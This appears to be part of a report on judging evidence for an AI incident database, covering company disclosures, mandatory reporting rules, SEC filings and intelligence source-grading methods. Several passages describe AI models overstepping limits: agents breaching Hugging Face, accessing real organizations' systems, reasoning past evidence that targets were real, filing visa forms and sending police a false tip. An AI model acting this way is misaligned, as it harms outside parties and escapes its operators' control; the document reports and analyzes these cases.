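xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two scandals in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X. On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The next day xAI conceded that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, against company policy. It did not name the person. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on.

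On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. X acknowledged the posts that day. Musk then said that Grok had been too eager to please its users, which put part of the blame on them. On July 12, xAI apologized and instead attributed the posts to a change in its own code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It stressed that the underlying language model, which it sells to other businesses, was not at fault.

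Anyone could confirm the events because the posts were public, but the causes were harder to confirm. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after the May scandal, so outsiders could see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed that instruction on July 8. This supports xAI's account that it had made a change itself. Nobody outside the company could check who had altered the instructions in May. An editor could write that Grok produced the posts and that xAI attributed them to a code change, and leave out any claim about what Musk or his employees wanted.

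### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach is the best-confirmed of these cases, because the victim found it before the company responsible did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven an intrusion from start to finish, but did not know whose system it was.

OpenAI later gave its own dates. The breach lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. The public admission came eight days after the breach ended and two days after OpenAI noticed the activity. Critics focused on the longer delay. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report, counted from the start of the breach.

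Hugging Face used its own logs to support the claims that the intrusion happened and that AI was involved. The claim that the models were OpenAI's rests mainly on OpenAI's admission, which is strong evidence because it exposed the company to lawsuits and perhaps a criminal inquiry. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement is some evidence about fault because Hugging Face had the most reason to be angry, but he was not in a position to know what OpenAI's staff had intended.

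OpenAI was slower to admit the cause. It told reporters on July 21 that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a test. Three days later it promised a technical report but gave no date, and Fortune (2026) described its president, Greg Brockman, as dodging journalists' questions. By the end of July, the victim had published far more than the company responsible, as Forlini (2026) complained in the title *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published the full report on August 26.

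Both accounts changed over time. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its statements about how long the breach had lasted and which outside parties were involved. Such corrections are normal in a fast investigation, and they are a good reason to date every claim that a record takes from a company.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic admitted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review and published six days later.

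Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. No journalist or victim could have reported these incidents, so without the admission there would be no record. This is the strongest reason to take company admissions seriously even when the company has something to gain. Anthropic did benefit from its post, which contrasted its own "proactive review" with OpenAI's case and stressed that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

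Anthropic later changed its account of the cause. In a July 30 post, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that a badly configured test was more to blame than the model's own dispositions. It attributed the bad configuration to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also conceded that the models had reasoned their way around evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. A record that quoted only the July post would give a more flattering explanation than the one Anthropic now accepts.

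Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" let the company accept the job of fixing the problem without conceding legal responsibility for it.

The number of incidents also changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Staff found it only while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The first count was honest but only a minimum, so an editor should have written "at least three".

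In a related case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute's report confirms the behavior of Anthropic's model from outside the company. It is also an admission by the institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

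On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had, for example, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

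On July 18, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, using a public website. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

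The police records confirm that the tip arrived and did no damage to an investigation, but not that Claude wrote it. That claim comes from Anthropic, and the explanation of how it happened in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) is "Anthropic's account, as relayed by police". A reader who sees both the company and the police in a news story could easily mistake one source for two. One source is enough in this case, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a false murder tip.

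The police and the company disagreed about how much the incident mattered. The department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families and criticized a delay of about two months. That understated the delay, since Anthropic told the department 81 days after the event. Anthropic had detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer.

The October disclosure also covered 20 incomplete visa applications that a model had filed on a live State Department website between May and August. The department said its systems had not been compromised, and no official processed the applications. Here, too, an outsider confirmed that little harm followed, but Anthropic is the only source for the cause.

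| Statement | What the company conceded | Delay before the public learned | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, May 2025 | Grok's replies and an unauthorized change | About a day | The replies, but not who made the change |
| xAI, July 2025 | Grok's posts and its own code change | Same day for the posts, four days for the cause | The posts and a change to the published instructions |
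| Anthropic, November 2025 | Spies used Claude | About two months after detection | Nothing that identified a target |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Its models broke into Hugging Face | Five days from the victim, who did not know the culprit; ten from OpenAI | The breach and the use of an AI agent |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Access to three organizations, later four | Over three months for the earliest of the three; over seven for the fourth | Little, since it named no organization |
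| Anthropic, October 2026 | Unintended actions, including the false tip | 83 days for the tip | The tip's arrival and its harmlessness |

The delays for OpenAI are counted from July 11, the first day of the breach. For most of these cases, an editor should give both the date of the event and the date the company found out. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company was slow to notice the event or slow to disclose it.

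### Statements that the law compels

Companies made most of the statements above voluntarily. Several laws now require some companies to report, which weakens the suspicion that they publish only what suits them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most high-risk rules to December 2027 | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | No individual reports |
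| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly reports by a new state office |
| US crash reporting for automated driving | In force since 2021, amended in 2025 | Five days for the most serious crashes | Data on crashes, except what companies mark as confidential |

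Most of the incident reports that companies make to governments will not help an incident database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the EU AI Act, providers report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities and not to the public. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. Companies could admit a great deal in these reports without the database's editors learning of it.

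The definitions are also narrow. SB 53 mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false tip in Philadelphia probably falls outside it. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 are much broader. They define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. This seems to cover the visa applications. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force said the same month that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

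Crash reports come closest to what an editor needs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and it publishes the data. A company that files a report concedes that the crash happened and that the system was on shortly before it, but not that the system caused it. The driver may have switched the system off, or another car may have been to blame. The written descriptions of the crashes would help most in determining the cause, but for years Tesla asked the agency to keep its descriptions confidential.

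A company can leave the most important fact out of a report it is legally required to file. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but not the dragging. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine gives other companies a reason to report fully, but editors should still treat a required report as the company's statement rather than an official finding.

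### What companies tell their investors

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about "material" facts, roughly those important to a reasonable investor, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Misleading statements can lead to lawsuits, so an admission in a filing is more trustworthy than one in a blog post, though much rarer.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how rare company admissions are. Of the AIID's 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies that had developed or deployed the system involved. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of these. They then searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

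| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit or investigation, but not the incident | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language matched both the incident's technology and its type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot had spread false information might warn that AI could be biased.

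Most of the seven incidents that companies specifically disclosed had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. Companies made no specific disclosures about the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI or the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content.

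The count of seven is slightly uncertain. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the lawsuits and investigations category, and Chincholikar and Chawla put the true number between five and seven. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents lowered the share of incidents without specific disclosure only from 97.7% to 92.5%.

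The study doesn't show that the companies broke the law. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and companies may have discussed others in press releases or on earnings calls, which the study left out. It also excluded 243 incidents involving private companies, which don't file such reports. (Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so investors will soon be able to compare its blog posts with its filings.)

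Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more data and a looser test. They combined incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and asked only whether a company's filings mentioned the same type of risk, before or after the incident. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the filings never did. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but in 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of risk involved when Gemini told a student to die, but not the kind involved when a change to Google's search cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Two language models from the same developer did most of the classification, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, but a human coder agreed closely with the main model on 100 incidents.

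*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the mentions were generic. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues suggest an AI version of the SEC's cyberattack rule, which requires companies to report material attacks within four business days. Such a rule would produce more admissions, though only of incidents that matter to investors.

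### What silence shows

A company's silence about an incident in its SEC filings is almost no evidence that the incident didn't happen, though defenders of a company sometimes argue that an incident can't have been serious if the company never mentioned it. The SEC study allows a rough test. Assuming all 307 incidents happened as recorded, the companies' filings failed to mention 300 of them, or 97.7%. Filings would fail to mention an incident that never happened almost 100% of the time. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, so a reader who starts out 20% sure that an incident happened would end up 19.6% sure.

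A company's silence is stronger evidence that no incident happened when the law requires a public report. If a carmaker reports 95% of the fatal crashes that it must report, a missing entry has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which lowers a reader's estimate that a crash happened from 20% to about 1%. This holds only if the deadline has passed, the rule clearly covers the crash and the agency publishes the entry. When reports stay confidential, as in California, the public sees no entry whether or not the company reported, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

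Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat a company's silence as a confession. In court, silence can count as agreement with an accusation only if a reasonable person would have denied it in the circumstances. A large company faces far more accusations than it could answer, and its lawyers will often advise against answering any of them, so its silence is poor evidence of guilt. Skipping one direct question while answering others is somewhat more telling. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar repeated a question that the company's first reply had not answered, about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the tests before July 23. An editor can record that the question went unanswered, but should not infer the answer.

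Companies may also be silent because they don't know. Anthropic could not have mentioned its January incident before it found the transcripts, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had sent it. A developer may know even less about what a customer did with its model, which matters for Anthropic's and Palantir's statements on the Minab strike. A record should therefore show whether a company denied a claim, declined to comment or was never asked, and give the date.

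## Intelligence source grading: reliability, credibility and confidence

An editor who has a company statement, a court filing and three newspaper articles about an incident has to tell readers how far to trust each one. Intelligence agencies have faced the same problem since the Second World War. Many grade the source and the information separately, and American agencies also state how confident they are in their conclusions. They usually do this in secret, for a few officials who can ask questions. An incident database publishes its judgments to everyone, including people who want to discredit them, so it can't simply copy the method.

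### The Admiralty system

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the best-known grading system during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. An evaluator gives the source of a report a letter for reliability, meaning how trustworthy it generally is, and gives the information a number for credibility, meaning how likely that item is to be true, whoever supplied it. A possibly true report from a usually reliable source is graded B3.

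The labels below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a set of tags that lets software read the grades. The explanations paraphrase the US Army's 2006 manual on human intelligence.

| Grade | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source, who has always been reliable |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information before |
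| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Untrustworthy, with a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it, and it is logical and fits what else is known |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
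| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed, possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, illogical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgment |

F and 6 aren't the worst grades, even though they come last on their scales. A new informant starts at F and may turn out to be excellent. Grade 1 concerns corroboration, while grades 2 to 5 concern how probable the item seems, so an item can be both confirmed and improbable, for instance when several sources repeat the same unlikely story. The Army manual partly addresses this problem by requiring independent confirmation, but a grader in a hurry may not know whether the sources are independent.

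### Three AI incident reports, graded

Here is how an editor might grade three kinds of report, claim by claim:

| Report | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dietderich's letter about Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | The motion had false citations | B1 |
| The same letter | AI produced some of the errors | B2 |
| Anthropic's November 2025 report on espionage | AI did 80 to 90% of the work | B3 |
| The same report | Claude sometimes made up data | B2 |
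| An anonymous user's screenshot | A chatbot insulted a religious group | F3 |

The law firm gets a B because it is normally careful but had just filed a defective motion. Its opponents found the false citations themselves, so the claim that the citations were false gets a 1. Nobody outside the firm could confirm how its lawyers had written the motion, but invented citations are typical of language models, so the claim that the lawyers used AI gets a 2.

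Anthropic's B for reliability is much easier to dispute. Outsiders confirmed some of its later disclosures, as when the Philadelphia police found the false murder tip in their records, but its first count of incidents in 2026 was too low. Yann LeCun, who thought the espionage report served the company's political interests, would presumably have chosen a C or a D. The two credibility numbers are easier to defend, because no outsider could check the 80 to 90% figure and anyone who has used a language model knows that it sometimes makes things up.

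The screenshot gets an F because nobody knows who posted it, and a 3 because chatbots have produced similar messages. If the editor tries the same prompt and gets the same insult, the number could improve to 2, but the letter would stay at F because the editor has learned nothing about the person who posted it.

The system has no obvious place to record that a statement went against its source's interests. Dietderich's admission deserves extra weight for that reason. But the letter grade covers the firm's general record, not its motive on one occasion, and graders are supposed to choose the number without regard to the source.

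### Can graders keep the two scales apart?

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades on short reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2.

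The 87% that people often cite as proof that graders confuse the two scales is weaker evidence than it looks. Because 74% of the reports were graded B2, at least 74% of the sources got a B and at least 74% of the items got a 2. Graders who made the two decisions entirely separately would then have given B2 at least 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74). The worse problem is that readers learn very little from a grade that three out of four reports share.

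Baker and Mace then compared the grades officers gave on an intelligence course with their school's official answers. The officers differed from the school about one time in seven on reliability and about half the time on credibility, which the Army called accuracy at the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

Samet's own experiment had 37 Army captains, all close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers. (Another 12 completed both sessions, but Samet excluded them for incoherent answers.) The captains did four main tasks in each of two sessions, two weeks apart:

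1. They read 100 pairs of reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, and they chose the more likely attack.
2. They estimated how likely a report with a given letter was to have each number, and the reverse.
3. They gave a probability for each combination of letter and number.
4. They gave a probability for each letter alone and each number alone.

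In the second task, only 10 of the 37 treated the scales as independent, as the Army's manual required. The others expected an A to come with a 1 and a C with a 3. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments separately.

The captains gave much more weight to the number than to the letter, choosing the report with the better number about three-quarters of the time. On average, they gave an A1 report a 96% chance of being true, E1 75%, A5 38% and E5 14%. A drop of two letters had about the same effect as a drop of one number.

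The captains agreed well about the order of the grades but not about what each grade meant. Individual estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. For E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, estimates ranged from about a third to certainty. Two officers could therefore read the same grade and plan differently. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that accounts for everything, including the source's record. A small majority of the captains, 21 to 16, also preferred one scale.

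The formula for updating odds helps to explain why reliability and credibility have separate scales, and why the resulting two-part grade is awkward to use. An item's plausibility apart from its source sets the odds before the report, and the source's reliability determines the likelihood ratio that multiplies them. A report from a source with a ratio of 4 raises the probability of an item from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to only 31%. Keeping the two inputs apart is sensible, but a grade of B4 leaves the reader to combine them, and Samet's captains did so in very different ways.

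### Mismatched grades in later experiments

In 2023 Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported that analysts were less consistent with themselves when the letter and the number disagreed, as in A5 or E1. This inconsistency would be a serious problem for incident records, because distrusted newspapers often print claims that are easy to confirm.

The finding did not hold up well when Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*. Their participants were 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Participants saw only the grades, not the information. They rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be and how likely they would be to use it, and they answered most of the questions twice.

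Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring formula had skewed the 2023 results, because it tended to give smaller errors to ratings near either end of the scale. A1 and E5 get such ratings, so they would look consistent whatever people did. With a formula that slightly penalizes extreme ratings instead, partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1 had the smallest errors in both groups. Rescoring the 2023 data gave the same result. They also compared grades that should get equally moderate ratings. The matching grade C3 had an average error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. They call the evidence inconclusive.

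When analysts judged whether an item was accurate, they gave the source's letter grade and the information's number grade about equal weight, except that they rated E1 above A5. When they judged whether the same item was trustworthy, they followed the letter in every comparison. The public did much the same. A reader deciding whether to trust an item will therefore probably look at who published it, even when the next column gives a better clue to whether it is true.

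Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that grading methods like these hide subjective judgment when they should guide it. They suspect that a grade of B2 is popular because it makes a report sound valuable without making the grader look overconfident or careless. They would replace rigid scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context. The experiments support their criticism but did not test such guidelines.

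### American rules on sources and confidence

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required US intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, implemented this through directives. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, weigh alternative explanations, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

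ICD 203 and its companion on sourcing, ICD 206, use words instead of a letter grade. Analysts cite their sources and write "source descriptors", short notes on factors that affect a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information and the chance of deliberate deception. Dietderich's motive would fit in such a note. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement", which assesses the evidence as a whole and identifies the most important sources. In December 2024 ODNI added a standard, ICS 206-01, for citing publicly available information, commercially available data and open source intelligence, the kinds of material an incident database uses.

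For probability, analysts choose from a fixed list:

| Either term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

People understand official lists of probability terms less well than vocabularies based on ordinary usage, so an editor who uses the official terms should also print the percentages they stand for.

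Analytic confidence is separate from source reliability and credibility. It describes how strong the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of sources and how well analysts understand the topic. Agencies usually rate it high, moderate or low. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because officials kept confusing the two.

The rule did not end the confusion. A 2019 paper released by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence officers, traces the problem to the first version of ICD 203, from 2007. That version required confidence statements without defining the levels. Agencies mostly agreed on the names of the three levels but not on the criteria. All put the quality of the sources first, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.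 Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, much as the Army's graders had chosen B2. The paper considers improving the levels, replacing them or leaving them alone, but makes no firm recommendation.

### Why "likely, with low confidence" is coherent

A low-confidence judgment can still be probably true, although many readers take "low confidence" to mean "probably false". For example, two editors might each estimate the chance that driving software was on during a crash. One has records of 1,000 similar crashes, and the software was on in 650 of them. The other has records of 20, and it was on in 13. Both estimate 65%, which is "likely" on the American list, but the second editor should have less confidence in the estimate because it is based on fewer crashes.

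Suppose both editors learn of ten more crashes, and the software was off in all of them. The first editor's estimate falls from 65% to 64% (650 of 1,010), while the second's falls from 65% to 43% (13 of 30). The second editor was right to report low confidence, because the original estimate was based on far fewer crashes.

The same distinction applies to single events. An editor who has only an anonymous official's word may think it 65% likely that a system was in use during an accident, but that evidence is weak, and the editor knows of an unread log that could settle the question. An editor who has read the log and found it ambiguous might also say 65%, with much higher confidence, because little evidence remains to be found.

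A very high probability leaves little room for doubt about the evidence. The National Intelligence University accepts the statement that the invented country of Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. Arithmetic supports this. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, since otherwise they should change it now. If someone is 97% sure, there can therefore be at most a 6% chance that better evidence will lower their estimate to 50% or below. (If that happened 6% of the time and they became certain in every other case, the average would be 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%.) For someone who is 65% sure, the limit is 70%.

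An analyst might be almost certain of an event if the informant is honest, but have serious doubts about the informant. Those doubts should lower the probability the analyst assigns to the event.

### Curveball

The informant code-named Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him without checking whether he was telling the truth. The only American official who met him before the Iraq War, a doctor, came away with doubts.

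Curveball's claims became a main basis for the October 2002 US intelligence estimate that Iraq had mobile weapons plants. The estimate also expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs but, according to the National Intelligence University, did not explain what its confidence levels meant. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged plants to the UN Security Council. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Curveball had invented his story, and he admitted it to the Guardian in 2011.

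On the Admiralty scale, he should have started at F for reliability, since the Americans had no record of dealing with him. The system could have failed on the credibility number. His account was detailed, technically sensible and in line with what analysts already believed, which is close to the definition of a 2, "probably true", and a competent liar with the right training can produce such an account.

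His reports also seemed to be corroborated, because Powell cited four sources. But one was a defector whom the DIA had identified as a fabricator in May 2002, and that warning never reached the analysts who used the defector's report. An official who graded credibility by counting sources would have rated the claim about mobile plants a 1.

A small doubt about a source should greatly reduce how much the source's report changes a reader's belief. Suppose an honest engineer would tell this story 80% of the time if the plants existed and 1% of the time if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 80, which raises a reader who starts at 20% to 95%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the engineer is a fabricator, who would tell the story half the time whether or not the plants existed, the ratio falls to about 13 and the reader ends at 77%. If the chance of fabrication is one in two, the ratio is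 about 2.5 and the reader ends at 39%. Another 99 reports from the same man would do little to change this, because a fabricator can produce those as well.

AI incident databases are vulnerable to the same mistake on a smaller scale. Someone who has read about earlier chatbot scandals can easily invent a plausible new one.

### The origin of COVID-19

Intelligence agencies expressed their uncertainty about COVID-19 far more carefully. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of a review that President Joe Biden had ordered, followed by another report in June 2023. The CIA announced a new position in January 2025.

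| Most likely origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | After the CIA's change, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an infected animal | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | Four agencies and the council | Four agencies and the council |
| A laboratory incident | FBI, moderate confidence | FBI, moderate; Department of Energy, low | FBI, moderate; Department of Energy and CIA, low |
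| Undecided | Three agencies, including the CIA | The CIA and one other | One agency |

The agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon. On the main question, their split was narrower than it sounds. One agency might have put a natural origin at 55% and another a laboratory origin at 55%, in which case the two would have disagreed by ten points. They published no percentages, so outsiders can't tell. Most of them were also judging the same limited evidence, and China had withheld the records that might have settled the matter. A count of five against three is therefore not a vote among eight independent witnesses. (The FBI and the Department of Energy did reach their conclusion for different reasons, which makes their agreement worth somewhat more.)

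The confidence levels soon dropped out of public debate. When the Wall Street Journal broke the news in February 2023 that the Department of Energy now considered a lab leak the most likely origin, it mentioned the department's "low confidence" in the article but not in the headline. Two days later the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Fox News that a laboratory incident was most likely, without giving the bureau's confidence level. In April 2025 the White House replaced government pages about COVID-19 with one that presented the lab leak as the pandemic's true origin.

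People on the other side had also made mistakes. In February 2020, when hardly anyone had examined the evidence, a group of scientists published a letter in the Lancet condemning suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made. Opponents of the lab theory could fairly point out that the Department of Energy had low confidence in its judgment, but every agency that favored a natural origin also had low confidence in its own.

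The CIA's announcement came two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long argued for a lab leak, became its director. Its analysts had done the work under his predecessor, William Burns, but the timing gave critics a reason to suspect politics. The CIA also put its low confidence and its judgment that a laboratory origin was "more likely" in the same sentence, a combination ODNI had tried to prevent. It published no evidence with the statement, which left people who already distrusted the CIA with nothing to check and gave those who welcomed the conclusion no reason to be as cautious as its analysts.

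Editors can't stop partisans from dropping a caveat, but they can make it harder by putting the doubt in the sentence people are most likely to copy. The caveat in "One anonymous official said the system was in use" is harder to remove than the one in "The system was probably in use (low confidence)", because removing it means cutting the subject of the sentence.

### Grading the outlet, the article or the claim

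Intelligence officers who have dealt with an informant for years can compare the informant's reports with what happened later. Editors of a public database rarely have such a record for a newspaper. If they checked 20 of an outlet's AI stories and found 18 correct, the outlet's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, which could justify either a B or a C. On political subjects, the editors would also have to decide which stories were correct, which is often what the two sides are arguing about.

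Unlike most informants, a newspaper would learn its grade and could campaign against it. If a database gave the New York Times a B and Fox News a C, or the reverse, half of its readers would have a simple reason to reject everything else in it. Partisans already dispute the ratings that companies and academics give news outlets. Making the grades machine-readable, as people who share reports of cyberattacks can do with the Admiralty tags, would add to the damage, because other programs could discard every source below a B without anyone reading the reasons.

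An outlet's overall record can also be a bad guide to the story in question. An outlet that published 1,000 stories and got 30 wrong has an accuracy of 97%. If 20 of the stories were about AI companies and 8 of those were wrong, its accuracy on that subject was 60%.

| What the editor grades | What the editor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet | Many stories that someone has checked | One grade covers its best and worst subjects, and partisans will attack it |
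| The article | Its documents, named sources and corrections | An article can be right about the event and wrong about the cause |
| The claim | All the evidence for one statement, grouped by origin | It takes the most work, and critics can still dispute the judgment |

Grading articles avoids the fight over an outlet's general character, but a single grade still covers both good and bad information. Reuters correctly reported that Sullivan & Cromwell had apologized but oversimplified the cause of the errors. A B for the whole article would be too low for the apology and too high for the explanation. Grading each claim separately solves this and fits the sensitivity check, which also works claim by claim.

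An editor can then describe the sources in plain words, as ICD 206 requires, and skip the letter. For the health report with the invented studies, a note might read:

> Someone probably used ChatGPT for some of the citations. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. The archived report contains a string that ChatGPT is known to leave behind, and readers can search for it. No official has confirmed or denied the use of AI.

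A critic who disagrees has to offer another explanation for the string. If the department later explained how it compiled the citations, the editor could revise the first two sentences and give the date and reason for the change.

Writing such a note for every claim would be impossible, since one person has created most of the AIID's new records. Editors could limit the notes to claims that somebody seriously disputes, such as whether an AI model helped choose the target in Minab. Most records, like the one about the law firm, would need no notes.

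Critics can also attack the editor's judgment. ODNI has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about politicized work, and it doesn't rely on one person to judge whether a report meets its standards. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes a process with two raters, written comments and a third person as a check. Using several raters helps because individual ratings against these standards agree poorly even after training, while averages over groups of three or more are much more consistent. For a disputed incident, two editors with different politics could each write down a probability and their reasons before seeing the other's. If one wrote 60% and the other 75%, the record could say "likely" without either editor changing their estimate. If they wrote 30% and 80%, the database should publish both numbers and the reasons for each, because an average of 55%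 would hide the disagreement.

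## Measured media bias: slant, accuracy and choice of stories

Even if editors grade individual claims, critics will still object that an outlet is biased. They may mean that it words stories to favor one party, gets facts wrong, or ignores stories its own side would rather not hear. Researchers have measured all three, mostly for American political news.

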